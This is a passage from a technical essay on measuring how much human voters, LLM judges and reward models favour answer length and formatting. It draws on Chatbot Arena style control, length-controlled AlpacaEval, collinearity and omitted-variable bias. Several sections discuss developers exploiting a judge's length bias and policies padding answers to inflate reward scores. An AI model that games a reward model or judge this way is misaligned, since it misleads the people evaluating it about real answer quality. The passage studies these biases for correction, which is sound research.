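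A separate model estimated how much the coefficient on length varies from person to person. The average was 0.23 standard deviations of a person's own ratings, and the standard deviation across people was 0.17. If the coefficients are normally distributed, about 9% of people would rate a longer answer lower, other things equal. An alternative estimator with weaker assumptions was too imprecise to confirm that the differences are stable. If they are, a reward model that scores an answer the same for every user will reward length too much for some users and too little for others.

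### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Li and colleagues published their pairwise regression on Chatbot Arena votes in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group that then ran the site. For an answer from model A and an answer from model B,

P(A's answer wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Here β is a model's strength, and z₁ to z₄ are the relative differences in token length, lists, headers and bold text, rescaled to make the coefficients comparable. The site calls the method style control.

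In April 2025 a second post, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added the number of emojis and a language model's classification of each answer's tone. These are the coefficients from both posts:

| Attributes in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
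| Length, formatting, emojis and tone | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 |

Between two equally strong models, an answer that is one standard deviation longer on this measure should win about 56% of votes. Length has by far the largest coefficient, as in PRISM, and adding other attributes barely changes it. The coefficient for lists drops from 0.111 to 0.031 once length is included, because much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contained them.

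Emojis and tone had small coefficients, none larger than 0.043 in either direction. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of raw comparisons, but that figure also reflects the strength of the models that wrote the very positive answers, and the length and formatting of those answers.

When style control included both length and formatting, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Claude 3 Opus rose only to 14th when LMSYS controlled for length alone, but to 8th when it controlled for formatting alone. A model's adjustment is an attribute's coefficient multiplied by how much the model's answers differ from its opponents' on that attribute, so a model with unusually plain formatting can gain a lot even when the coefficient is small.

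The regression was still in use in 2026. Arena, a company formerly called LMArena, has taken over the site, and its *FAQ* still describes the method as a Bradley-Terry model with additional features for style control. The company has published the code, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* explains that the method also gives more weight to comparisons involving models with fewer votes.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two changes relevant to the method. In August 2025 Arena returned its web search leaderboard to the plain Bradley-Terry model, because style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat. A style coefficient estimated on one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another. In May 2026 Arena added two terms to the regression for several leaderboards, including text, to handle votes from a new source, ordinary chats in which the site inserts a comparison between two randomly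 chosen models. Voters in these comparisons favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat.

Correcting for position is much easier to defend than correcting for length. Appearing on the left doesn't make an answer better, so all of the left side's advantage is bias, whereas a longer answer may well be better.

### A judge's choices at equal length

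AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the baseline model. The original benchmark reported each model's average probability of beating the baseline. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues fitted

P(m's answer wins) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ_m · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x),

where m is the model, b is the baseline, ΔL is the difference in length and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The last term is the instruction effect described earlier, with γ_x for the difficulty of instruction x. The length-controlled win rate is the average of this probability over all instructions, with ΔL set to zero.

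Chatbot Arena estimates one length coefficient, 0.249, for all models. Here each model has its own coefficient, φ_m, estimated from that model's comparisons with the baseline. This is more flexible, but it gives no single coefficient to compare with Arena's.

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. On the original benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was concise and 64.3% when it was detailed. After the correction, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. Claude 2.1's corrected win rate still rose from 18.2% with concise answers to 30.3% with detailed ones. The remaining differences could mean that the correction was too weak, or that some of the extra detail was useful.

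The rankings changed most for models whose answers were much shorter or longer than average. A version of GPT-4 with answers about half as long as the baseline's rose 20 places, and its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Several openly available models with long answers fell by eight places. Some of those models had been trained on preferences, and Dubois and colleagues suggest that their developers had exploited the judge's bias.

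*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that the length-controlled win rate could still be manipulated. When the paper varied the length limit given to a version of Llama 3 8B trained to obey such limits, the length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. A developer could therefore still gain several points by choosing the best target length.

Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an automatic judge, uses difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, and researchers can apply the same style control to the judge's choices. They sometimes report length alongside its scores too, as Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) do in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*. Readers can then decide for themselves how much a shorter answer is worth, instead of accepting the value built into a corrected score.

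### What a prediction at equal length assumes

A length-controlled score estimates how the judge would have chosen if the model's answers and the baseline's had been equally long. If the model's answers are usually twice as long, the regression has to predict choices between mostly hypothetical answers. To do this, it needs the right curve for the effect of length and enough comparisons at similar lengths to estimate that curve.

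Correcting for length can inflate win rates when answers are deliberately truncated. In an extreme case, Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was only 3.7%, but a simple regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. The penalty on the length coefficient, described earlier, reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. A simpler correction, which averages the win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate on shorter ones, did much worse. The same truncation raised its result by 40.8 points.

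The prediction also assumes that shortening an answer would leave everything else about it unchanged. The main objection to such corrections is that stronger models may write longer answers for good reason. LMSYS concedes this, noting that an answer to a reasoning question may be both longer and better if it explains its steps. The regression has no variable for that explanation, so the length coefficient can include some of its value.

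Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of log length adds 0.10 in log-odds for the length itself and 0.15 for more complete content. A regression that doesn't measure completeness gives length a coefficient of 0.25. If a strong model writes answers twice as long as its opponent's, the correction takes 0.25 × 0.693 = 0.17 off its lead. About 0.10 of that was for completeness, so the strong model loses credit for better answers. A model that doubles its length by padding gets the same deduction, which is appropriate in that case.

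In experiments by Weng and colleagues, better scores did not depend on longer responses. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Its average score on an instruction-following benchmark and two parts of Arena-Hard rose from 20.5 to 32.0, and its responses grew from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens. A second version, trained with a bonus for brevity among the better responses, scored 32.3 with 2,845 tokens. A larger model, GLM-4.7-Flash, kept almost all of its improvement with responses about a third shorter. But the token counts include the reasoning that models write before answering, so the answers themselves may have shrunk by less than a third.

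Equal length also may not be the right comparison, and Dubois and colleagues call it a simplifying assumption. Someone choosing a chatbot will receive its answers at the length it normally writes, and choosing a length that suits the question is part of the chatbot's skill. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* instead proposes stating the desired length in the prompt. The models then have to write good answers of that length, so nobody has to predict what such answers would have been like.

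### What people pay and what a reward model pays

The coefficients from PRISM and Chatbot Arena measure people's preferences, while AlpacaEval's measure those of a language model acting as judge. None of them measures a reward model's preferences. A reward model trained on Arena votes might favor length as much as the voters do, more than they do, or less, and only a regression on the reward model's own scores can show which.

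Suppose such a reward model has a length coefficient of 0.40 on the same responses, with the same attributes and in the same log-odds units as the voters' 0.249. Its coefficient then exceeds the voters' by about 0.15, a difference that leaves out any overvaluation of length the model shares with them. PRISM's 5.56 can't be used in this subtraction because it is in rating points and refers to different responses.

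A judge's preference for length can cause problems even when it resembles people's, as happened with AlpacaEval. The benchmark's developers did not correct for length at first, because the data they analyzed showed similar biases in people. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, model developers could exploit the judge's preferences in ways that, according to Dubois and colleagues, would probably not have worked on people.

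They also compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with Chatbot Arena's. Correcting for length raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for an improvement was weak (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena had not yet introduced style control, so its ranking still included any effect of length on people's votes. If the improvement is real, it suggests that the judge had favored length more than human voters did. It doesn't suggest that the right weight on length is zero, since the voters favored length too.

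How much raters value length also depends on the lengths of the answers they read. Half of the answers in PRISM had 57 words or fewer, and at that length another sentence can easily add something that was missing. The value raters placed on extra length there is weak evidence about whether a reward model should give a higher score to an answer that grows from 218 to 847 tokens, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

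## When length, formatting and detail vary together

Answers with lists tend to be longer, which is why the coefficient for lists on Chatbot Arena fell once the regression included length. When attributes are correlated like this, a problem called collinearity, least squares still gets the coefficients right on average over many samples, but the separate coefficients can be far off in any one sample.

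### How correlation inflates the variance of a price

If the remainders are independent and equally variable, the variance of an estimated price is

Var(p̂ₖ) = σ² / [Sₖ(1 − Rₖ²)].

σ² is the variance of the remainder, and Sₖ is the sum of squared within-prompt deviations of attribute k, which grows with the number of responses. Rₖ² is the share of attribute k's variation that the other attributes predict, so the denominator is the variation in the residual from the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem. Statisticians call 1/(1 − Rₖ²) the variance inflation factor. With only two attributes, Rₖ² is the square of their correlation.

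| Correlation | Variance multiplied by | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.40 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 7.1 |

A correlation of 0.5 between attributes reduces precision only a little. At 0.9, an analyst needs 5.3 times as many responses to get the precision that uncorrelated attributes would give.

With more attributes, the variance inflation factor can be large even when no single correlation is. If length has a correlation of 0.4 with each of five attributes that are uncorrelated with one another, the five together predict 80% of the variation in length, and the variance of the length coefficient is five times what it would be if length were uncorrelated with them.

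### The price of the bundle

Suppose an analyst has 100 responses in which length and detail have a correlation of 0.9. Both are measured in within-prompt standard deviations, and the part of the reward score they don't explain has a standard deviation of 1. One set of coefficients is 0.40 for length and 0.10 for detail, and another is 0.10 for length and 0.40 for detail. Their predicted scores differ by 0.30 × (length − detail), which has a variance of only 0.018 because length and detail are nearly equal in most responses. If the first set is true, the second leaves 1.8% more variance unexplained. Sampling error can easily hide a difference that small in 100 responses, but not in 1,000.

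The standard error of each coefficient is 0.23, so an estimate of 0.40 for length has a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.85. But both sets of coefficients imply that a response one standard deviation longer and one standard deviation more detailed scores 0.50 higher. This sum has a standard error of 0.10 and a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.70, because when the regression overestimates one coefficient it tends to underestimate the other, and the errors largely cancel. If length and detail were uncorrelated, the standard error of the sum would be 0.14.

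*Average group effect of strongly correlated predictor variables is estimable* (Tsao, 2018) proves a general version of this result. For q standardized variables, the variance of their average coefficient approaches σ²/q² as their correlations approach 1, compared with σ²/q when they are uncorrelated. Tsao's example is a classic dataset on the heat given off by 13 cement samples, whose four ingredients form two strongly correlated pairs. The four separate coefficients have standard errors between 14 and 39, and one is negative. The averages for the two pairs are 14.7 and 17.9, with standard errors of about 1.5.

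In the limiting case, the attributes always vary in fixed proportion. If every fact in a set of responses takes exactly 20 words, and each additional fact raises the score by 0.10, the reward model may add 0.10 per fact and nothing for words, or 0.005 per word and nothing for facts. It may also add 0.20 per fact and subtract 0.005 per word. All three possibilities fit the scores perfectly, and more responses of the same kind can't distinguish between them. Many statistics programs drop one of the two variables and attribute the whole combined effect to the other. Lamparth and colleagues assume there is no exact redundancy when they define a reward model's reliance on its attributes. Their assumption still allows attributes that are almost redundant, for which the coefficients are unique in principle but hard to estimate.

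The bundle price is enough to predict the scores of ordinary responses, but training may produce responses that are not ordinary. A policy that learns to pad its answers adds length without detail, which raises the score by 0.40 per standard deviation under the first set of prices above and by 0.10 under the second. Tsao's *Group least squares regression for linear models with strongly correlated predictor variables* (2018) treats any prediction that breaks the usual relationship between the variables as extrapolation. An audit of a reward model has to make such predictions, because it tests how the score changes when length grows and quality doesn't.

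### Why shares depend on the order

Analysts often want to know how much of the variation in scores is due to length. A common approach is to add attributes to the regression one at a time and credit each with the increase in explained variance. When attributes are correlated, the credit each receives depends on the order in which they are added.

Suppose a reward model gives length a weight of 0.50 and detail a weight of zero, and the two again have a correlation of 0.9. If length enters the regression first, it accounts for all the explained variance. If detail enters first, it accounts for 81% because it predicts length so well, and length accounts for the remaining 19%.

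The ratings in PRISM show a milder case. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, the twelve attributes together added 6.1 percentage points to the explained variation. When the seven that matched survey questions enter the regression first, they add 3.1 points and the other five, which include length, add 3.0. When those five enter first, they add 3.6 points and the seven add 2.5.

Shapley values, a game-theory rule for dividing a joint payoff, average each attribute's contribution over every order in which the attributes could be added to the regression. For the two groups in PRISM, the shares are 2.8 points for the surveyed attributes and 3.3 for the group that includes length. Twelve attributes would have about 479 million orders, but the calculation needs only 4,096 regressions, one for each subset.

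Shapley shares don't depend on the order in which attributes enter the regression, but they don't measure how much each attribute affects the reward. In the example where detail has no effect on reward, its Shapley share is still about 40%, because it gets half of the 81% it explains when it enters first. A developer would be wrong to take this as evidence that the reward model rewards detail. The shares split the overlap between correlated attributes by a convention, regardless of which of them affect the reward.

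Gelbach (2016), in *When Do Covariates Matter?*, addresses a related question: when adding several attributes changes the price of length, how much of the change is due to each? The answer uses the formula for omitted-variable bias,

p(length alone) − p(length, all attributes included) = Σₖ pₖdₖ,

where pₖ is the price of added attribute k in the full regression and dₖ is the slope from regressing that attribute on length alone. Each term is one attribute's contribution, and no order is involved.

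Suppose the true coefficients are 0.20 for length and 0.10 each for headings and lists. Length has a correlation of 0.6 with both, and they have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. A regression on length alone gives it a coefficient of 0.32. Adding headings lowers this to 0.219, and then adding lists lowers it to 0.20. Headings therefore seem to explain most of the fall, but lists would seem to explain just as much if they were added first. Gelbach's formula attributes 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06 of the fall to each.

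The formula removes the dependence on order but does not make the coefficients more precise. If headings and lists are too closely correlated to estimate their coefficients separately, their individual contributions will be just as uncertain, although the total of 0.12 may be well determined. The formula is exact only for least squares. In a logistic regression on votes, adding an attribute can change the length coefficient even when that attribute is uncorrelated with length.

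### Remedies from housing economics

Large houses tend to have more bedrooms and bathrooms and bigger gardens, so housing economists have always faced collinearity in hedonic regressions. Bourassa, Hoesli and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on hedonic price modeling*, conclude that better data and machine learning have helped with other problems, but collinearity remains "by definition, an intractable problem". The usual remedies discard some information or add an assumption.

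Dropping a variable makes the remaining coefficients look precise, but they absorb the effect of the dropped variable. In the earlier four-answer example, dropping headings raised the length coefficient from 0.40 to 0.54. Combining variables into an index, such as one number for size or comfort, avoids this false precision. But the index has a single coefficient for the whole group, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to stop rewarding length or headings.

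Gau and Kohlhepp (1978), in *Multicollinearity and Reduced‐Form Price Equations For Residential Markets*, compared stepwise regression, which selects variables one at a time, with principal components regression, which replaces them with uncorrelated combinations. They generally favored principal components. For length and detail, the two components are their sum and their difference. Dropping the difference, which varies little, means assuming that both attributes have the same coefficient, so the true coefficients of 0.40 and 0.10 would both be estimated as 0.25.

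Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, makes a weaker version of the same assumption. In the length and detail example, a penalty that lowers the bundle price by 5% halves the difference between the two prices, giving 0.31 and 0.16 on average. *Ridge Estimators in House Valuation Models* distinguishes between predicting a house's sale price and inferring how the price would respond to a change in one characteristic. The penalty can be worthwhile for an appraiser, who needs the prediction. A reward-model audit needs the inference, and moving the two prices toward each other can hide the difference the analyst is looking for. More flexible methods don't solve the problem. Desmet (2000), in *Hedonic Prices and Colinearity*, found a neural approach more successful overall than partial least squares, another method built on combinations of variables, but neither produced coefficients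 with acceptable signs and sizes.

The remaining option is to bring in outside information. Atkinson and Crocker (1987), in *A Bayesian approach to assessing the robustness of hedonic property value studies*, combined housing data with a range of prior beliefs and reported how the estimates varied. They concluded that systematic use of prior information could "break the collinearity deadlock" in their data. Gilley and Pace (1995), in *Improving Hedonic Estimation with an Inequality Restricted Estimator*, restricted their estimates using prior information from submarkets about the value of characteristics. The restricted estimates beat least squares in many of their tests. However, the prior has the most influence where the data are weakest. If an analyst assumes that length has little effect on reward and has few responses to test this, the estimate will mostly reflect the assumption. For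 a reward model, an effect measured by editing responses would be a better source for the prior than an analyst's opinion.

### How much attributes overlap in preference data

In published preference data, length is often less closely correlated with quality than in the example with a correlation of 0.9. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset for training reward models, includes human ratings of several qualities. Helpfulness has a correlation of 0.943 with correctness but only 0.085 with response length and 0.060 with rated verbosity. Including both helpfulness and correctness in a regression would multiply the variance of each one's estimated coefficient by at least nine. Adding length would inflate these variances very little further. However, these correlations are across the whole dataset and could differ among responses to the same prompt.

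In other datasets, length and formatting both correlate with preference. *BA-DPO* (2026) analyzed MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons with four human judgments each. In 58.7% of the judgments, one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and the longer one won 73% of the time. Responses with markdown formatting beat those without it by a similar margin, 2.7 to 1. If formatted responses were also longer, adding the two advantages would count some wins twice.

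*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) jointly estimated how such attributes were associated with votes, using about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French-language site similar to Chatbot Arena. Many of the associations with formatting, length and language overlapped. The associations with bold text and varied vocabulary were the most stable.

*PIKA* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.31 between response length and a reward model's scores, across 5,000 prompts with five responses each. The longest response received the highest score 30.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. The correlation pools all prompts, so it also reflects arbitrary differences in score level between prompts.

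The correlation between length and sycophancy can change sign from one setting to another. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, found a correlation of 0.18 between response length and a sycophancy score over 1,200 responses. Within prompt categories, the correlation ranged from −0.16 to 0.55. The study's data could not show whether its judges favored length or whether flattery takes more words, and it recommends designing the comparison so that length is fixed. Lamparth and colleagues found the opposite association in 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for model and prompt. An analyst therefore can't use a correlation from one dataset to correct regression coefficients in another.

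Tests of reward models can also mix the effects of length and formatting. *BiasReducer* (2026) selected pairs in which one response was at least 1.3 times longer and had at least as much markdown, but people preferred the shorter one. A reward model that chooses the longer response may give too much weight to length, markdown or both, and its accuracy on these pairs doesn't show which.

### Creating responses that vary independently

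A reward model can score any text, so an analyst can address collinearity in the original data by writing new responses in which length, formatting and detail vary independently.

Market researchers took this approach in the 1970s with conjoint analysis. They showed people hypothetical televisions that combined screen size, brand and price in planned ways, rather than inferring tastes from the televisions on sale, where large screens tend to come with high prices. The simplest plan is a full factorial design, which uses every combination of attribute levels equally often. No attribute then predicts any other, and every variance inflation factor is 1.

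For the four-answer example, a factorial design would use answers of 100 and 200 words with either no headings or four, in every combination. The imaginary reward model scores the 100- and 200-word answers 0 and 0.277 without headings, and 0.200 and 0.477 with them. The longer answers average 0.277 more, and dividing by log 2 gives the correct length coefficient of 0.40, even if the analyst leaves headings out of the regression. All four answers also help estimate the coefficient on headings, so this doesn't require a second experiment.

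The design also measures interactions. Here there is none, because doubling the length adds 0.277 with or without headings. However, the number of versions grows quickly. Five attributes with two levels each need 32 versions of every response, and ten need 1,024. A fractional factorial design uses a selected subset of these versions, but it mixes some effects together. With three attributes and four of the eight versions, the estimated effect of each attribute also includes the interaction between the other two. This is risky for formatting, since Wang and colleagues found that deleting headers and lists together lowered the score far more than the two separate deletions combined.

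An analyst who already has a large dataset may need only a few new responses to separate the effects of length and detail. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, study a consumer who learns the value of goods from bundles, using the same least-squares formula. In their model, adding more of the popular bundles slows learning, while adding bundles that break the usual correlations speeds it up. In the example with 100 responses, length and detail seldom differ, so the most useful additions are long answers with little detail and short answers with a lot. Ten such pairs, with each attribute one standard deviation above or below average, would cut the standard error of the length coefficient from 0.23 to 0.11. Reaching the same precision with ordinary responses would take over 300 more.

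If the reward model's training data contained few examples of an unusual combination, such as a long answer with little detail, its scores for such answers are extrapolations and may not match how much it rewards length in ordinary answers. They are still informative about training, because a policy that produces such answers will receive those scores. The harder problem is writing the answers, because changing an answer's length nearly always changes its content too.

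## Quality that the regression leaves out

Leaving quality out of the regression biases the coefficients on the other attributes. Collecting more responses narrows the standard errors but doesn't remove the bias, although it does reduce the imprecision caused by collinearity.

### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose that, within each prompt, a reward model's score is

r = p_L L + p_Q Q + e,

where L is length, Q is quality and e is unrelated to both. An analyst who can't observe quality regresses the score on length alone. The least-squares slope is the covariance of score and length divided by the variance of length, so

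p̂ = cov(r, L)/var(L) = p_L + p_Q cov(Q, L)/var(L) = p_L + p_Q d.

Here d is the slope of quality on length, or how much better a response tends to be when it is one unit longer. Gelbach's formula has the same form, but it needs data on the added attributes, and there are no data for Q. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, summarize the bias as the omitted variable's "impact times its imbalance". Here the impact is the price of quality and the imbalance is d.

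Suppose length and quality are both measured in within-prompt standard deviations. One unit of length adds 0.40 to the reward score, one unit of quality adds 0.80, and quality rises by 0.50 on average with each unit of length. A regression that leaves out quality would estimate the effect of length as 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.80, twice the true value. If a developer then subtracted 0.80 per unit of length from every score, the corrected reward would penalize each unit of length by 0.40 at equal quality.

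The estimate can also have the wrong sign:

| True length price | Slope of quality on length | Estimated length price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | −0.60 | −0.08 |
| −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

In the last row the reward model penalizes length, but the regression estimates a positive price for it because longer responses are better. With these prices, any slope above 0.25 reverses the sign. The opposite reversal, in the third row, occurs only if longer responses are clearly worse, which might happen if a model rambles on questions it can't answer.

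Adding more attributes to the regression doesn't always reduce the bias. Suppose half the variation in length comes from headings, which are unrelated to quality and affect the score only through length. The other half comes from content, and each extra unit raises quality by one unit. The slope of quality on total length is then 0.50, and the estimated length price is 0.80, as before. Once the regression includes headings, the remaining variation in length comes only from content, where the slope is 1. The estimated length price rises to 1.20, and headings get a price of −0.80 although they have no direct effect on the score.

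Omitting quality can also bias the estimated excess price. Suppose the gold reward has a length price of 0.10 and a quality price of 1.20 on the same scale. Regressions without quality give length prices of 0.80 for the proxy and 0.70 for the gold reward, so the estimated excess price is 0.10, but the true one is 0.30. The bias would cancel only if both rewards had the same quality price.

### Stand-ins for quality

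The natural remedy is to add a measure of quality to the regression, but every available measure is imperfect. The table gives the length price that each of several measures would produce in the example where the true price is 0.40.

| Quality measure in the regression | Estimated length price |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| Correctness label | 0.72 |
| One noisy human rating | 0.52 |
| Average of four such ratings | 0.44 |
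| Gold reward with its own preference for length | 0.16 |

Correctness labels come from an answer key or a program, so they exist mainly for tasks where developers least need a reward model. They are also coarse, since two correct answers get the same label even if only one explains its reasoning. The table assumes that correctness accounts for 0.10 of the 0.50 slope and completeness for the other 0.40, and that the two are unrelated among answers of equal length. Controlling for correctness would then remove only a fifth of the bias.

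Human ratings can cover completeness and clarity too, but they are noisy. If a rating equals true quality plus random error, the regression gives

p̂ = p_L + p_Q d(1 − λ),

where λ is the share of the rating's variance that reflects true quality among responses of the same length. This share is lower than the rating's overall reliability, because fixing length removes some of the variation in quality and none of the noise. In the table, three quarters of a single rating's variance is true quality, but λ is only 0.69, so 31% of the bias remains. Averaging four independent ratings leaves 10%.

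Averaging ratings doesn't remove errors that raters share. In PRISM, participants tended to judge longer answers as more factual. If that tendency was partly mistaken, an average over many participants would contain the same error.

It is practical to score every response with a gold reward, but the gold reward may also favor longer responses. The table's gold reward equals true quality plus 0.30 per unit of length. When two responses have the same gold reward, the longer one must have lower true quality, and the regression wrongly attributes the effect of that lower quality to length. This lowers the estimated length coefficient by 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24. If the gold reward added 0.50 per unit of length instead, the estimate would be exactly zero, and the analyst would conclude that length has no effect on the reward model's score.

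Noise in the quality measure raises the estimated coefficient on length here, and a preference for length in that measure lowers it. A measure with both faults can therefore give the right estimate by accident, and the regression output would not show that this had happened.

An analyst can try to control for quality without defining it by adding text embeddings to the regression. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes from a text. It may miss important differences in quality, since a proof with one wrong sign can have almost the same embedding as the correct proof. It may also contain so much information about length that controlling for it leaves hardly any variation in length from which to estimate length's effect on the reward.

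### What housing economists learned about missing variables

Housing economists rarely know the true value of a characteristic, so they have tested their methods on simulated markets. In *On the Choice of Functional Form for Hedonic Price Functions*, Cropper, Deck and McConnell (1988) gave 200 simulated buyers known preferences and had them bid for houses with the attributes of real ones in Baltimore. They fitted six kinds of price equation to the resulting prices and compared the estimates with what buyers were willing to pay for a little more of each attribute.

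Some of the equations used a Box-Cox transformation, which replaces an attribute z with (zᵏ − 1)/k, where k is estimated from the data. A k of 1 gives a straight line, and a k near 0 gives a logarithm. When every attribute was included, the Box-Cox equations did best. In one set of simulations, their average error was about 13% of the true value, compared with 48% for a linear equation.

The ranking of equations changed when Cropper and colleagues replaced floor area with the number of rooms. Equations with squares and products of the attributes now did badly, and underestimated the value of one minor neighborhood characteristic by about 600%. In such equations each implicit price depends on several coefficients, and leaving out a variable biases more of them. The linear Box-Cox equation did much better. This suggests that the flexible curves and interactions that make a reward regression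 more realistic could also make its estimates less reliable when quality is left out.

Later work weakened that conclusion. In *Which Hedonic Models Can We Trust to Recover the Marginal Willingness to Pay*, Kuminoff, Parmeter and Pope (2010) used data on about 104,000 sales in Wake County, North Carolina, to simulate markets of 2,000 houses. They left out three neighborhood characteristics: median income, the share of residents under 18 and the distance to a shopping center. Then they added a constant for each census tract, a small statistical district. The table shows the average bias over 11 characteristics, as a percentage of true value, for the simplest and the most flexible equations.

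| Equation | Nothing omitted | Three omitted | Three omitted, tract constants added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 40% | 81% | 43% |
| Quadratic Box-Cox | 13% | 71% | 26% |

With 2,000 houses instead of 200, the flexible equation was no longer worse than the linear one when variables were missing, and with tract constants it was clearly better. The constants removed most of the added bias, because the missing characteristics were similar for houses in the same tract.

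Prompt effects in a reward regression play the same role as tract constants in a housing regression, but the quality that biases the estimated effect of length differs between responses to the same prompt, just as the number of bathrooms differs between neighboring houses. When Kuminoff and colleagues instead chose the three missing variables at random, so that bathrooms or floor area could be among them, the bias with tract constants rose to 50% for the linear equation and 31% for the flexible one.

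They also compared sales of the same house before and after a new highway shortened commutes, which controls for every characteristic of the house that stayed the same. The estimated value of a shorter commute was off by 17% to 34% when the regression included all the relevant variables, and by 49% to 56% when it left out neighborhood income and age, which changed over the same period. Comparing a response with an edited version of itself likewise controls for everything the edit leaves unchanged, but not for anything else the edit changes.

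### How strong omitted quality would have to be

If an analyst can't measure quality well, the next best option is a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how much quality would have to matter to overturn the result. In the example, the estimate is 0.80, so the true length price is zero only if p_Q × d = 0.80. If the slope d is 0.50, the reward would have to rise by 1.60 per unit of quality, and the analyst can judge whether that is plausible.

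Cinelli and Hazlett apply this reasoning to a survey in Darfur, where people injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 scale of favorable attitudes to peace. A critic might suggest that people in the center of a village were both more often injured and more favorable to peace. If the injured were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the center, people there would have to score about 0.4 higher than other villagers to explain the whole result. A difference that large is hard to believe in small and fairly uniform villages.

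Many researchers check more casually by adding some control variables. If the coefficient hardly moves, they conclude that omitted variables are not a serious problem. Oster (2019), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, shows how this can fail, using a simulation in which education has no effect on wages but two components of ability affect wages and are related to education. Without controls, the education coefficient is 0.202. Controlling for the component that varies a lot reduces it to 0.002, while controlling for the one that varies little leaves it at 0.200. The second result looks stable only because the control explains almost none of the variation in wages (R² rises from 0.4% to 1.3%).

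Oster therefore scales the movement in the coefficient by the movement in R². The simplest version of the adjustment, which needs restrictive assumptions, appears in the online guide *Coefficient Stability*:

p* = p₁ − δ(p₀ − p₁)(R_max − R₁²)/(R₁² − R₀²).

The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the regressions without and with controls. R_max is the R² the regression would reach if it also included the omitted variables. The ratio δ compares how strongly the omitted and measured variables are related to the attribute of interest, so δ = 1 means equally strongly. With δ and R_max both set to 1, the misleading 0.200 becomes about −0.02, which is zero apart from rounding.

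The length coefficient on Chatbot Arena barely changed when the regression also controlled for formatting, emojis and tone. None of these controls measures whether an answer was right or complete, so the small changes are weak evidence that quality matters little.

The choice of R_max can decide the result. Suppose that adding controls to a regression on reward scores lowers the length coefficient from 0.80 to 0.60 and raises R² from 0.20 to 0.45. With δ = 1 and R_max = 1, the adjusted coefficient is 0.16. Oster suggests setting R_max to 1.3 times the R² with controls, which gives 0.49. She chose 1.3 because about 90% of results from a sample of randomized studies survive the adjustment at that value. The lower R_max makes sense for wages or ratings, which contain noise that no variable could explain. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so any unexplained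 variation comes from the text or from a wrong functional form. Setting R_max to 1 is therefore the more cautious choice for reward models.

In one test on data about education and wages, Oster found that the range from this method included the true effect in 89% of cases, while the ordinary confidence interval did so in 62%. But researchers often report only the δ that would make the effect zero. Masten and Poirier (2026), in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, show that a much smaller δ can reverse its sign. As δ approaches 1, very large coefficients of either sign can become consistent with the data. For one outcome in a 2020 economics paper they reanalyzed, a zero effect required a δ of 9.1, but a δ of 0.998 allowed the opposite sign. When they assumed that the bias was at most three times the size of the estimate, the δ needed for the opposite sign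 rose to 3.4. An analyst who wants to rule out a negative length price should therefore report the δ for a change of sign, along with any limit assumed on the bias.

Cinelli and Hazlett propose a measure that anyone can calculate from a published regression table. Their robustness value is the share of the remaining variation, in both the attribute and the outcome, that an omitted variable would have to explain to bring the coefficient to zero:

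RV = ½[√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²], with f = |t|/√df,

where t is the coefficient divided by its standard error and df is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of observations minus the number of coefficients. A length price with t = 10 has a robustness value of 9.5% if there are 10,000 degrees of freedom, but only 1% if there are a million. In a very large dataset, an omitted variable too weak to notice can produce a highly significant coefficient.

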